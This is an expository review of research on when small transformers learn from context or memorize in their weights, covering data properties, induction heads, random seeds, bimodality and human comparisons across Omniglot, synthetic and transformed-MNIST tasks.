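# Learning from context or memorizing: how training data and random seed decide what small transformers do

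## Two ways to get the same answer, and how to tell them apart

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence, such as the words of a sentence, and predicts what comes next. Large language models are transformers with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Researchers who study how transformers learn often train much smaller ones on artificial puzzles, where they can control the data. In many of these puzzles, the network can get the right answer either from its input or from its weights, where training has stored it. Which one it uses depends on the training data, on how long training lasts, and sometimes only on the random numbers used in the run.

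### From a list of pairs to a prediction

A common puzzle uses a list of labeled items. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) uses handwritten characters as items and whole numbers as labels. The network receives eight item-label pairs followed by a query, an item whose label it has to supply.

The network turns each item and label into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each usually with two parts. The first part, attention, moves information between positions. It compares the vector at one position with the vectors at earlier positions, converts the comparisons into shares that add up to one, and uses those shares to bring in a weighted average of the other positions' contents. The feedforward part, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), applies the same nonlinear function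 to each position separately, so it can transform what attention has brought in but cannot move information between positions. After the last layer, a linear map gives every possible label a score. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to lower the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label.

A simplified model from Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, makes the arithmetic of attention concrete. Suppose that exactly one of N items in the context matches the query. The match then receives the share

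$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+N-1},$$

where β is a learned number that sets how strongly attention favors a match. With N = 100 and β = 0, the match gets 1%, like everything else. With β = 10 it gets 99.6%, and attention in effect copies the matching item's label. The MLP in this model receives only the query item, so all it can do is map that item to a label it has learned.

In-context learning (ICL) means predicting from the current input, with no change to the weights. In-weights learning (IWL) means predicting from associations stored in the weights during training. The term "in-context learning" also has a looser meaning. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) measured it in this looser sense, as the difference in a language model's loss between the 500th and the 50th token (roughly, word) of a text.

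ICL is only loosely tied to attention, and IWL to MLPs. As some evidence for the link, *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found that a penalty on large weights in the MLP layers helped ICL to last, while the same penalty on the attention layers did not. But *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) reported that transformers trained without MLPs still memorized, storing the associations in the final linear map. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) traced an ICL circuit that ran mostly through an MLP.

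### One training sequence, two probes

Suppose item X always has the label 23 during training and item Y always has the label 24, out of 1,600 possible labels. The table shows a training sequence and two tests built from it, adapted from examples by Singh and colleagues.

| Sequence | Answer by ICL | Answer by IWL | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: Y 24, A 0, X 23, Y 24, X 23, B 1, X 23, Y 24, X ? | 23 | 23 | 1 in 1,600 |
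| Context probe: Y 1, X 0, Y 1, Y 1, X 0, X 0, Y 1, X 0, X ? | 0 | 23, which does not count as an option | 1 in 2 |
| Weights probe: A 0, C 2, F 5, B 1, Y 24, D 3, H 7, G 6, X ? | no match to copy | 23 | 1 in 1,600 |

On the training sequence, a network that uses ICL finds X earlier in the list and copies its label, 23. A network that uses IWL can ignore all eight pairs and produce 23 from its weights. Y appears as often as X so that a network can't rely on naming the most common label in the list.

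A network can pass the context probe only by using its input. The experimenter reassigns the labels 0 and 1 to the two items for each sequence and compares only the network's scores for those two labels. Nothing in the weights favors the correct label, so recall alone gets half of the answers right. Chan and colleagues normally ran this probe on characters that were not in the training data, so the network had no learned labels to recall. When they repeated it with familiar characters, the results were only slightly better.

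A network can pass the weights probe only by recall. X keeps its trained label, 23, but neither X nor 23 appears among the pairs.

The context probe does not offer the memorized label as an option, so a network that follows its context there may still rely on recall when that label is available. Singh and colleagues tested this by swapping the labels in the context, so that X carried 24 and Y carried 23. The ICL answer for X is then 24 and the IWL answer is 23. Networks that had learned 12,800 classes of character gave the context's answer more than half the time for a while, but networks that had learned 1,600 classes never did.

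The weights probe has a different weakness. It uses sequences that lack the correct label, which are unfamiliar to a network if every training sequence contained it. In the same experiments, networks with 100% accuracy in training improved only very slowly on this probe. A low score can therefore mean either that the network has stored no association or that it has stored one but fails to use it on unfamiliar sequences. Some networks also mix recall with copying and don't clearly pass either probe.

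### Equal loss, different mechanism

Training accuracy cannot distinguish two strategies that give the same answers, and the loss is not much better. In Nguyen and Reddy's simplified model, attention and the MLP each contribute a number in favor of the correct label, and the loss depends only on the sum. If the sum is 4, the loss is log(1 + e⁻⁴), about 0.018, whether attention contributes all of it, the MLP does, or they share it.

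In practice, two strategies rarely have exactly the same loss. Singh and colleagues saw the training loss keep falling while ICL gave way to IWL, and they suspect that attention never matches quite perfectly, which would give recall a slightly lower loss. But a falling loss curve doesn't reveal its cause unless researchers can calculate beforehand what loss each strategy should produce. Gibson and colleagues could do that because their task was simple enough for exact calculation and its strategies differ in loss. The training curve flattened near the calculated values as the network moved from one strategy to another.

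This situation is called underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Only incidental choices such as the random seed determine which predictor it returns, and the predictors can behave very differently on other data. The context and weights probes reveal such differences in behavior, but networks that do the same task equally well can also differ internally. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks, an older design for sequences, to track whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy, but the smallest group of units that carried the answer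 had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. A single network can also have more than one possible explanation. In very small networks that compute logical functions, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found several circuits that each reproduced the same network's behavior.

The best-known circuit for ICL is the induction head. As Olsson and colleagues describe it, two attention heads (the units that compare and copy information in an attention layer) work together in different layers. The earlier head copies information about each token into the next position. The later head can then find the position just after a previous occurrence of the current token and raise the score of the token there. After A B … A, the circuit favors B, whatever A and B are.

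Musat and colleagues found an induction head and a memorized lookup side by side in one two-layer transformer. Learning concentrated on four directions in weight space. Three of them made up the induction head, with one each for attending to the previous token, matching the query, and reading out the result. The fourth mapped a token directly to its memorized partner. The network could do in-context learning with only the first three directions and in-weights learning with only the fourth. A single network may therefore use both mechanisms to some degree.

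The two circuits do interfere with each other during training, though. The lookup formed first, and a fully formed lookup provably shrinks the induction head's learning signal to roughly the fraction of training examples that the lookup cannot answer correctly. If 10% of queries involve tokens too rare to memorize, and the memorized partner is wrong for 10% of the rest, the induction head gets about 19% of the signal it would otherwise get.

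### What a seed fixes

A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. These always include the initial weights and usually the order of the training data. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) varied both by training language models of five sizes with nine new seeds for each size. In their software, a new seed also changes how documents are packed into training sequences. In artificial tasks, the seed can change the dataset too. For one variant of their experiment, Singh and colleagues grouped tokens from a language model's vocabulary into classes with a clustering method that starts from random points, so each clustering seed produced different classes.

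When two seeds give different outcomes, the cause could be the starting weights, the data order or the data themselves. The experimenter has to vary one at a time to tell which. Musat and colleagues isolated the effect of the starting weights in a three-layer transformer with one attention head per layer, which can build an induction head from any of three pairs of layers. Changing two numbers in the initial weights changed which pair formed the induction head, and the boundary between outcomes was very sharp in places. The circuit that formed was not simply the one whose own parts started out largest.

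### Two clusters, two stable states, or one passing phase

Bimodality is one of three patterns in training results that are easy to confuse. It describes a collection of runs whose outcomes fall into two clusters, with few in between. Nguyen and Reddy saw it when they trained about 250 networks with different seeds. They set the number of distinct items close to the threshold at which training switches from memorizing to in-context learning (ICL). Networks tended either to acquire ICL fairly early or not to acquire it at all before training stopped.

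Bistability is the stronger claim that two different solutions are each stable under further training on the same data. Two clusters do not establish this, since networks might still gain or lose ICL after the experiment stops. In Nguyen and Reddy's theory, a network that has acquired ICL keeps it if there is no penalty on large weights. If the penalty falls mainly on the attention head, ICL fades as the MLP slowly finishes memorizing. Their analysis of contexts with exactly equal numbers of the two labels shows something closer to bistability, because the network's starting values can lead it either to ICL or to a different and possibly worse solution.

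Transience occurs when a strategy appears during a training run and later fades in the same run. Singh and colleagues reported it for in-context learning. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) proposes that this happens because training moves toward the memorizing solution throughout, and the network first reaches a simplified version of it that happens to approximate the general solution. Gibson and colleagues found that the general solution was temporary at intermediate levels of data diversity, but their evidence suggests that it lasts indefinitely above a second diversity threshold.

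Transience can also look like bimodality. If every network starts using ICL and later stops, but the seed changes the timing, then measurements at a single training step can show some networks using ICL and others that haven't started or have already stopped. Telling transience and bimodality apart requires measuring networks from many seeds repeatedly during training.

### "Memorizing" does not always mean ignoring the context

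A network that memorizes can ignore the context entirely in the character task, but not in the task Gibson and colleagues used. Each of their training sequences comes from one of K Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. The memorizing network uses the context to identify which of the K chains produced the sequence, then retrieves that chain's transition probabilities from its weights. This works on new sequences from those chains and requires less context than estimating the probabilities from scratch, but it fails on chains outside the training set.

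Such a network both memorizes and depends on its context, which Gibson and colleagues also count as a form of in-context learning. Showing that a network can learn a new rule from its input therefore requires a sequence from a new chain, because scrambling the context could also worsen a memorizing network's predictions. One can test whether a memorizing network uses its context by swapping in a sequence from another familiar chain, keeping the final state the same, and checking whether the prediction changes.

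## Handwritten characters: which properties of the data favor learning from context

Large language models can learn from examples in their input, although their developers don't design the training for that purpose. Chan and colleagues suspected that this ability comes partly from the statistics of language. Language is bursty, meaning that a name that is rare overall often occurs several times in a document that mentions it. A few words are very common, while many are rare. A word can also mean different things in different documents, though it usually keeps one meaning within a document. Chan and colleagues built these properties into the handwritten-character task and varied them to test whether they lead a transformer to in-context learning (ICL).

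### The task

The characters came from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. Earlier work on learning from a few examples typically gave items new labels in every sequence, which forces a network to use the context. Chan and colleagues kept each character's label fixed throughout training, so a network could also get the right answer through in-weights learning (IWL).

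In a bursty sequence, the query's character appeared three times among the eight pairs, and so did one other character. In the remaining sequences, the pairs were random. With 1,600 characters, eight random pairs include the query's character in only about one sequence in 200, so a network has to recall the label. The share of bursty sequences therefore controls how often the context is useful.

The transformer had 12 layers with eight attention heads each. A small image-processing network, trained together with the transformer, turned each drawing into a vector. Training ran for 500,000 steps.

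### What each change did

The table gives the direction of each effect. The share of bursty sequences was 90% in every experiment except the one that varied it.

| Property of the training data | Range | Context probe | Weights probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burstiness | Different shares of bursty sequences | Rises | Falls |
| Number of classes (characters) | 100 to 1,600, then 12,800 | Rises | Falls |
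| Labels per class | One to several | Rises | No result reported |
| Variation within a class | One fixed image, one image with added noise, or 20 drawings | Tends to rise | Falls |
| Skew toward common classes | Zipf exponent from 0 to 3 | Falls | Rises for the ten most common classes, then drops at 3 |

Burstiness alone was not enough. Networks acquired ICL only when the data were bursty and also contained many classes.

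More classes means fewer encounters with each one, but that doesn't fully explain why recall got worse. When Chan and colleagues compared networks after equal numbers of encounters per class, the network with 1,600 classes was still much slower to memorize. To reach 12,800 classes, they rotated and mirrored the drawings and counted each version as a new character. Some characters look the same after a rotation or reflection, so the same picture could carry two labels. Part of the gain at 12,800 may therefore come from having several labels per class.

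In the experiment on labels per class, a character's label varied between sequences but stayed the same within each sequence. A model relying on memory could therefore only narrow the answer down to a few candidates, but it could get the exact label from the context.

Variation within a class made the task harder overall, but it hurt memorization more than ICL. This surprised Chan and colleagues, because different drawings of a character are harder to match with each other. *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling* (2025) puts more weight on exact repetition. It finds that many runs of tokens, even runs of 20 tokens, repeat within 2,048-token stretches of Wikipedia and two collections of web text, and argues that such exact copies help language models keep ICL. The two ideas are compatible if variation slows recall and exact copies make matching easier,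 and the balance could differ between datasets.

### Common and rare characters in one dataset

In the experiments without skew, every character was equally common and no network kept both abilities. Chan and colleagues then drew the characters from a Zipf distribution, in which the character ranked x has probability

$$p(x)\propto\frac{1}{x^{\alpha}}.$$

The exponent α sets the skew. At α = 0 all characters are equally common. With 12,800 characters, the ten most common ones account for 0.08% of draws at α = 0, 29% at α = 1 and 94% at α = 2.

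At α = 0, the networks learned from context and memorized nothing. As α grew, scores on the context probe fell and recall of the ten most common characters improved. Near α = 1, both scores were high. Based on the formula, this is probably because ten characters appear often enough for the network to memorize them, but 71% of draws are still rarer characters, for which it needs the context. The networks did not memorize the rarer characters at any exponent. At α = 3, even recall of the top ten declined, because three characters made up 97% of the data.

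*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) offers a theory that fits this pattern. In its simplified model, the network learns one predictor that uses recall, another that uses the context, and a gate that combines them for each query. The network relies on recall when training has supplied enough examples for an accurate answer, and on the context when examples are scarce, as long as the training data are diverse and the context is useful. A Zipf distribution contains both common and rare items, so a single network could recall the labels of the common ones and copy those of the rare ones from the context.

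Word frequencies in many languages also follow a power law with an exponent of about 1, but Chan and colleagues caution that the best value may depend on the training setup. Their probe may also exaggerate how much ICL declines at high skew, because its two labels, 0 and 1, were the two most common training labels in these experiments. The network therefore had to overcome strong associations to use them for new characters.

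A network that can learn from context also may not always do so. When Chan and colleagues let the networks choose among all labels instead of just 0 and 1, those trained at α = 1 did noticeably worse on the context probe because they named labels from the context less often, though they still scored well above chance.

### Recurrent networks

Chan and colleagues also tried recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time and carry forward a fixed-size summary. They tested a simple version and the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which has learned gates that control what the summary keeps. They trained 2-layer and 12-layer versions of each design, including the transformer, and ran each version 15 times with different learning-rate settings. None of the recurrent networks beat chance on the context probe. They were also no better than the transformers on the weights probe,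 so a stronger tendency to memorize does not explain their failure on the context probe.

Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, likewise found no effective ICL in LSTMs on a similar task, even when the query came first so that the network could compare each later item with it. But they cite other experiments in which LSTMs and plain feedforward networks do learn from context, so the failure is due to these training conditions rather than a limit of the architecture. Attention compares the query directly with every earlier item, which probably makes matching much easier to learn.

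### What the averages can hide

Chan and colleagues trained five networks for most conditions, but three for within-class variation and for the Zipf exponents. Their graphs show the mean, with the standard deviation as a band or bar around it.

A mean of 80% on the context probe could come from five networks that each score about 80%, or from three that score 100% and two that score 50%, which is chance. A large standard deviation would suggest a split, but it would also fit scores spread evenly over a wide range. The individual scores are needed to distinguish these cases, and the difference matters most at α = 1, where the claim is that one network has both abilities.

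### A smaller version of the task

A 12-layer network that reads drawings is hard to take apart. Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, replaced the drawings with random vectors and the 12 layers with two. Each class k has a fixed random center μₖ, and every item from that class is

$$x=\frac{\mu_k+\varepsilon\eta}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}},$$

where η is fresh random noise and ε sets the variation within the class. The other settings are the number of classes K, the number of copies B of the query's class in the context, the share of bursty sequences and the Zipf exponent. A sequence normally has eight pairs. There are only 32 labels, so many classes share a label.

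The network has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a three-layer classifier. Reddy ran every experiment with six seeds. The seed changed the training and test data as well as the initial weights.

This small network reproduced the main pattern. Larger K, B and ε favored ICL and reduced IWL. At a Zipf exponent of 1, the network showed both ICL and IWL, though it again memorized only the common classes.

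Whenever some training sequences lacked a match for the query, Reddy's network always ended up memorizing. Reddy expected this, since copying cannot solve such sequences and so cannot minimize the loss. In the original experiment, however, Chan and colleagues got strong ICL even when 10% of sequences lacked a match. Their networks had many more labels to memorize, and some lost ICL later in training, so the difference may partly reflect how long memorization takes.

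Reddy suggests that memorization and ICL each develop at their own rate, and that once one has brought the loss close to zero, little error remains to drive the other. More classes and more variation slow memorization, while more copies in the context speed up ICL. With a Zipf distribution, the network memorizes the common classes early, but the rare ones keep the loss up until ICL forms. Memorization then stops before the network has memorized the rare classes.

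A larger set of items probably slows ICL too. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) measured how long a transformer took to acquire ICL in a task where it had to look up a token's partner in the context. The number of training steps followed

$$T=0.55\,V^{0.79}P^{2.25},$$

where V is the number of distinct tokens and P is the number of pairs in the context. Doubling V makes the wait about 1.7 times as long, and doubling P makes it almost five times as long. If the same holds in Reddy's task, extra classes favor ICL only because they delay memorization even more.

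The race also suggests how to get both abilities reliably. The network learned both strategies when Reddy mixed in sequences of new classes with random labels, which only ICL can solve, and kept some sequences without a match, which only recall can solve.

### Why ICL arrives suddenly

In Reddy's experiments, accuracy on the context probe rose slowly for a long time and then jumped. Before the jump, attention in the first layer was spread evenly. Afterward, each token attended to the one just before it, and the query attended to the correct label. This pattern is the induction head described earlier.

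During the slow phase, the network had learned to use the context in a cruder way, by guessing one of the labels it contained. With 32 possible labels and eight in the context, this raises accuracy from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8.

To check that the induction head was responsible for the jump, Reddy replaced the attention layers with a formula containing two learned numbers. One sets how strongly a token attends to its predecessor, and the other sets how strongly the query attends to a match. With the same kind of classifier on top, this reduced model showed the jump and responded to all the data properties as the full network did.

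Reddy then simplified further, to a loss that depends on three numbers. β₁ is the strength of attention to the previous token, β is the strength of attention to a match, and ξ measures how well the classifier reads the labels that attention brings it. For N pairs and L possible labels, the loss is

$$\log\left(1+(N-1)e^{-z}+(L-N)e^{-z'}\right),$$

with

$$z=\frac{e^{y}-1}{e^{y}+2N}\,\xi,\qquad z'=\frac{e^{y}}{e^{y}+2N}\,\xi,\qquad y=\beta\,\frac{e^{\beta_1}}{e^{\beta_1}+N}.$$

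Here z is the correct label's lead over the N − 1 wrong labels in the context, and z′ is its lead over the L − N labels not in the context.

All three numbers start at zero. At that point, changing β or β₁ has no effect on the loss, because the classifier cannot yet read what attention delivers. Only ξ has a slope to follow, and the size of that slope is

$$\frac{L-N}{L(2N+1)},$$

or about 0.044 with 32 labels and eight pairs. So ξ grows first, as the network learns to favor labels that are in the context. As ξ grows, increasing β begins to pay off, and as β grows, so does increasing β₁. Each improvement makes the next one more rewarding, and the loss drops sharply.

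The formula also predicts when this will fail. If every label appears exactly once in the context, guessing a label from the context is no better than guessing at random, so the initial slope is zero. Reddy tested this case with eight labels and eight pairs. The model acquired ICL with two of six seeds and moved slowly toward a worse solution with the other four.

In the formula, training starts at a saddle, where the surface is flat but slopes down in two opposite directions. In one direction, β and ξ are both positive, which leads to ICL. In the other, both are negative, so attention avoids the matching label and the classifier lowers the scores of the labels it receives. Small random differences near the start can determine which direction training takes. The full two-layer network was also unreliable when the numbers of labels and pairs were equal, and reliable when there were more labels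 than pairs.

Elsewhere, Reddy found that runs with different seeds were remarkably alike. But the graphs that show this similarity align the runs at the moment each one reaches 50% accuracy on the context probe. They show that the steps come in the same order, but they hide any difference in when the jump occurs. The later experiments with randomly transformed digits show that it takes many more than six runs to establish how often the same settings lead to different strategies.

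### Three directions for copying, one for recall

Reddy's simplified three-number formula leaves out memorization. Musat and colleagues used the training equations of an attention-only transformer to describe both memorization and learning from context. They proved that, for a family of tasks with suitable symmetries, weights that start within a small set of directions stay within it on average throughout training. A two-layer network with one head per layer has 28 such directions, and only the four described earlier grew appreciably.

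Their experiment tested selected directions in the trained network by removing everything else. The whole network scored 77% on the context probe and 22% on the weights probe. The three induction-head directions alone scored 75% on the context probe and 10% on the weights probe, while the lookup direction alone scored 1% and 99%. Removing any one of the three induction-head directions cut accuracy on the context probe to 5% or less.

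The jump from 22% to 99% shows how large the weakness of the weights probe described earlier can be. The whole network had stored nearly all the associations but usually failed to give them as answers, probably because the induction head kept adding support for tokens in the context even when none of them was correct.

How far the lookup weakens the induction head's learning signal, as described earlier, depends on two properties of the data. If f_r is the share of queries about tokens too rare to memorize, and f_v the share of the remaining queries for which the memorized partner is wrong, the induction head keeps a fraction

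$$f_r+(1-f_r)f_v$$

of its signal. Rare classes raise f_r, and giving each class several labels raises f_v, so the formula accounts for two of the effects that Chan and colleagues saw. Burstiness enters separately: if the matching pair appears b times in a long context, the signal is about b times as strong. That result assumes that matching pairs are a small part of the context. In the character task they made up three pairs out of eight, so there the theorem supports the direction of the effect more than its exact size.

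The experiment behind these numbers was small, with a vocabulary of 16 common and 64 rare tokens, 250 training steps and one seed, 0. In that run, 90% of tokens were rare, so by the formula the lookup could reduce the induction head's signal by at most 10%. The run does not show how often both circuits would form from other starting weights, although each repeat would have taken less than a minute. The comparison of starting weights in a three-layer network, described earlier, covered several thousand seeds, but only on data where memorizing was impossible.

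### People on the same puzzle

Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield gave a similar task to transformers and, across several experiments, to 530 people. Participants saw seven photographs and seven digits alternating in a ring around a query photograph. During training, the ring always contained a copy of the query, and the correct digit was always three steps clockwise from it. Participants knew that a fixed rule determined the answer, but they had to discover the rule from feedback. They could either find the three-step rule or memorize the digit for each photograph.

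The first experiment had four groups of about 30 people, and each person did 150 training trials. The queries were drawn with a Zipf exponent of 0, 1, 2 or 4, depending on the group. At 0, every query was new, so memorizing was useless. At 4, a single photograph was the query in 139 of the 150 trials. All four groups did about equally well in training, but their scores on the test, where chance was about 10%, were very different.

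| Learners and training data | Context probe | Weights probe |
|---|---|---|
| People, exponent 0 | 86% | 7% |
| People, exponent 4 | 17% | 97% |
| Transformers, exponent 0 | About 100% | Chance |
| Transformers, exponent 4 | About 10% | About 100% |

A third test paired a familiar photograph in the ring with a new digit, so following the rule and relying on memory led to different answers. People and transformers trained on diverse queries followed the rule, and those trained on repeated queries increasingly followed memory. A second sample of 120 people gave the same overall results.

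People and the transformer also solved the task in similar ways. The transformer, modeled on Reddy's, formed an induction head whose first layer linked each photograph to the digit three steps on. In a separate experiment, people viewed a blurred ring through a small clear window that they moved with the mouse. Those who had trained on diverse queries typically moved the window to the matching photograph and then to the digit three steps away. They visited the matching photograph in 85% of trials, compared with 43% for people trained on repeated queries. But the transformer links every photograph to its digit at once, while people link only the one they need.

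### Two kinds of learner, or one with both abilities?

Individual scores fell into two main groups. Of the transformers, 26.7% learned only from context, 66.7% only memorized, and 6.7% scored above chance on both probes. Most people also belonged to one group or the other, and only 5 of 127 did well on both. (The paper gives the number of participants in this experiment as 127 in one place and 121 in another.)

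These figures combine learners trained at different exponents. Training at 0 produces context learners and training at 4 produces memorizers, so the combined scores would form two clusters even if the seed had no influence. The transformers trained at an exponent of 1 are better evidence for bimodality. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield report that some of these learned from context and others memorized, although the settings were the same.

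The 6.7% of transformers with some success on both probes were also all trained at an exponent of 1. They had memorized some photographs, and for the rest they picked a digit at random from the ring, which raises the chance of being right from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 7. Reddy's networks did the same just before their induction heads formed. Training ended after 5,000 steps, and these transformers had not yet reached perfect training accuracy, so some might have changed strategy with more time.

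Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield conclude that the "sweet spot" at an exponent of 1 appears only when results are averaged across networks, and that no single network acquired both strategies from a Zipf distribution. Larger networks, with up to ten layers and four heads per layer, gave the same result. This directly challenges the finding of Chan and colleagues, who averaged over three networks.

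The two teams measured recall differently, so this does not quite settle the matter. Chan and colleagues tested recall on the ten most common characters. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield drew their test queries from the whole training distribution, which at an exponent of 1 includes many rare photographs. A network that learned from context and had memorized only the most common items could do well on the first test and poorly on the second.

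The averages could show whether any network has both abilities. With both scores rescaled so that chance is 0 and perfect accuracy is 1, the averages could add up to at most about 1 if every network had only one ability. A clearly larger sum would mean that at least one network had both. Chan and colleagues describe both averages as high, which suggests that the two abilities do coexist within their much larger and longer-trained networks, but plotting each network separately would be more convincing.

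Both abilities appear together in some learners trained on other data. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield drew half the queries evenly from all photographs and the other half from a Zipf distribution with an exponent of 2. To avoid being misled by averages, they multiplied each learner's two rescaled scores, so the product was high only if that learner did well on both probes. Of the 50 transformers and 50 people trained on this mixture, about 31 transformers and 17 people ended up in a group with high scores on both.

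People did better on the context probe when they saw the diverse queries before the repeated ones, and they memorized just as well. (The paper's methods section lists the two orders the other way round, but its results, figures and discussion agree with each other.) Transformers gained nothing from either order. As they learned from the second kind of query, they lost what they had learned from the first, whether that was the rule from diverse queries or what they had memorized from repeated ones.

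## Randomly transformed digits: identical settings, two kinds of outcome

In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022), Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues trained 32 networks at each setting, compared with Reddy's six seeds, and found that the results fell into two clusters. Nguyen and Reddy later credited them with this observation and offered an explanation for it.

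In these experiments, Kirsch and colleagues originally wanted a transformer to act as a general learning algorithm that improves with each labeled example of an unfamiliar problem. Training such a network takes thousands of different problems, far more than existing datasets provide, so they made their own from a single set of images.

### Thousands of tasks from one dataset

MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits from zero to nine. To make a new task from it, Kirsch and colleagues scramble all the images in the same random way and shuffle the ten labels:

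$$D=\{(A\bar{x}_i,\ \rho(\bar{y}_i))\},\qquad A_{jk}\sim\mathcal{N}\!\left(0,\tfrac{1}{N_x}\right).$$

Here x̄ᵢ is an original image, written as a list of Nₓ pixel values, and ȳᵢ is its label. A is a random square matrix and ρ is a random permutation of the labels. Each number in the transformed image is a random weighted sum of all the original pixels, so a person would see only noise. Every image of a 3 might be labeled 7 in one task and 0 in another.

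The transformation makes the images unrecognizable but roughly preserves the distances between them. With a variance of 1/Nₓ,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert A(x-x')\rVert^2=\lVert x-x'\rVert^2,$$

and for an image of 28 by 28 pixels the squared distance typically changes by only about 5%. Two similar threes therefore stay similar. A network that gives each new image the label of the earlier images it most resembles can solve any of these tasks, including ones with a matrix it has never encountered.

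A training sequence normally contains 100 images from one task. At each position the network receives an image and the correct label of the previous image, and predicts the current image's label. It makes its first prediction with no examples and its hundredth with 99, and the loss sums over all 100 predictions. The number of tasks, K, stays fixed during a run. Unlike in the character task, where items repeat, the context rarely contains an exact copy of the query, so the network has to identify which different drawings share a label.

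The context probe uses new tasks, each with a new matrix and permutation. A harder version applies the transformation to a different dataset, such as Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) or KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters). The first prediction on a familiar task serves as a weights probe because no labeled example comes before it.

The table gives accuracy on the hundredth image for networks trained only on MNIST tasks, averaged over three seeds. Chance is 10%. The last column gives the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the same examples by ordinary gradient descent.

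| Images in the new task | Transformer | LSTM | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 74% | 25% | 70% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 62% | 28% | 51% |
| KMNIST | 53% | 18% | 38% |
| Ten random items with random labels | 100% | 59% | 100% |
| CIFAR10 (photographs) | 19% | 12% | 15% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 15% | 11% | 10% |

So the transformer had learned something that carries over to images of clothing and Japanese characters, but hardly to photographs. The ten random items are the easiest case because they recur within the sequence, so the transformer only needs to find an exact match and copy its label.

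The LSTM's poor scores seem to come from its small working memory. Kirsch and colleagues varied how much information several architectures could carry along a sequence, and those with equal memory performed about equally well despite having very different numbers of weights.

### Memorizing tasks, identifying tasks, learning new ones

Kirsch and colleagues tested what a network had learned by subtracting its accuracy on the first image of a sequence from its accuracy on the last. They repeated this for networks trained on between one and about 16 million tasks, and found three phases.

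Networks trained on few tasks did not improve within a sequence. They had memorized the tasks, so they could label even the first image without seeing any examples. This is possible because each matrix leaves its own pattern in the transformed images, which can reveal both the task and the digit.

With more tasks, the networks improved within sequences from familiar tasks but not within sequences from new ones. Kirsch and colleagues call this task identification. The memorizing networks in Gibson and colleagues' Markov-chain task use the same kind of strategy.

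With still more tasks, the networks also improved on new tasks and new datasets. Across many runs that varied the number of tasks and the size of the network, this general learning required at least 8,192 tasks and a large enough transformer. For comparison, Kirsch and colleagues trained plain feedforward networks that received one image at a time. The number of tasks these networks could fit grew in proportion to their size, and they never generalized to new tasks.

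### Thirty-two seeds at each number of tasks

The change from identifying tasks to general learning was abrupt, so Kirsch and colleagues examined it more closely. They used MNIST and a small transformer with vectors of 64 numbers instead of the usual 256. For each of many values of K, up to about 15,000, they trained the network with 32 seeds and recorded each run's final training loss.

Almost every run ended in one of two clusters. When the number of tasks, K, was small, all the networks memorized, and their final loss rose as K increased. At about 6,000 tasks, some seeds found the general solution and reached a clearly lower loss, while others still memorized. At larger values of K, every seed found the general solution. The paper plots each run as a dot, but the text does not give the number of seeds, out of 32, that generalized at 6,000 tasks.

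The seed determined whether a network could learn a new task from its context or only recognize one from training. It did not necessarily determine whether the network used its context at all, because the memorizing cluster includes networks that use context to identify tasks.

Near the threshold, one strategy reaches a lower training loss than the other, so the loss can distinguish them and this is not a case of underspecification. At 6,000 tasks, the memorizing networks had the higher loss, so training several seeds and keeping the network with the lowest loss would have selected one that generalizes. Someone who trained only one network would have had no other loss to compare it with.

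Part of the split could also come from the data, because Kirsch and colleagues do not say whether they drew new matrices and permutations for each seed.

Kirsch and colleagues also tried to turn memorizing networks into ones that generalize. They were looking for grokking, a sudden improvement on test data long after the training loss has settled. Strong penalties on large weights can encourage it. They trained on Fashion-MNIST with 1,024 and 16,384 tasks, at three penalty strengths, for up to 200,000 steps, and none of the networks began to generalize. This shows that memorization can last a long time, but they did not follow memorizing and generalizing networks at the same K, which a test of bistability would require.

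### A threshold that moves, and a dataset without a clear split

Training loss is only indirect evidence of generalization, so Kirsch and colleagues also measured the loss on new tasks for networks with different seeds. On MNIST and KMNIST, the runs near the threshold again formed two groups. On Fashion-MNIST the transition was much smoother, although the networks still went through the same three phases. The split between seeds therefore depends on the images, the architecture and the training method. Networks can also reach the same final strategy through a gradual change.

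The threshold was also higher. In the enlarged graphs for this experiment in *Automating AI Research* (Kirsch, 2025), the transition occurs at 19,000 to 20,000 tasks for MNIST and 17,000 to 18,000 for KMNIST, so the figure of 6,000 is specific to one setup. A larger network might explain the difference, since it could memorize more tasks, but Kirsch does not give the network's size for these runs.

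That explanation would fit how Kirsch and colleagues interpret the memorizing cluster. They argue that as the number of tasks grows, it becomes harder for a network of fixed capacity to memorize them all or learn to identify each one. The results for feedforward networks support this, because their limit rose in proportion to their size.

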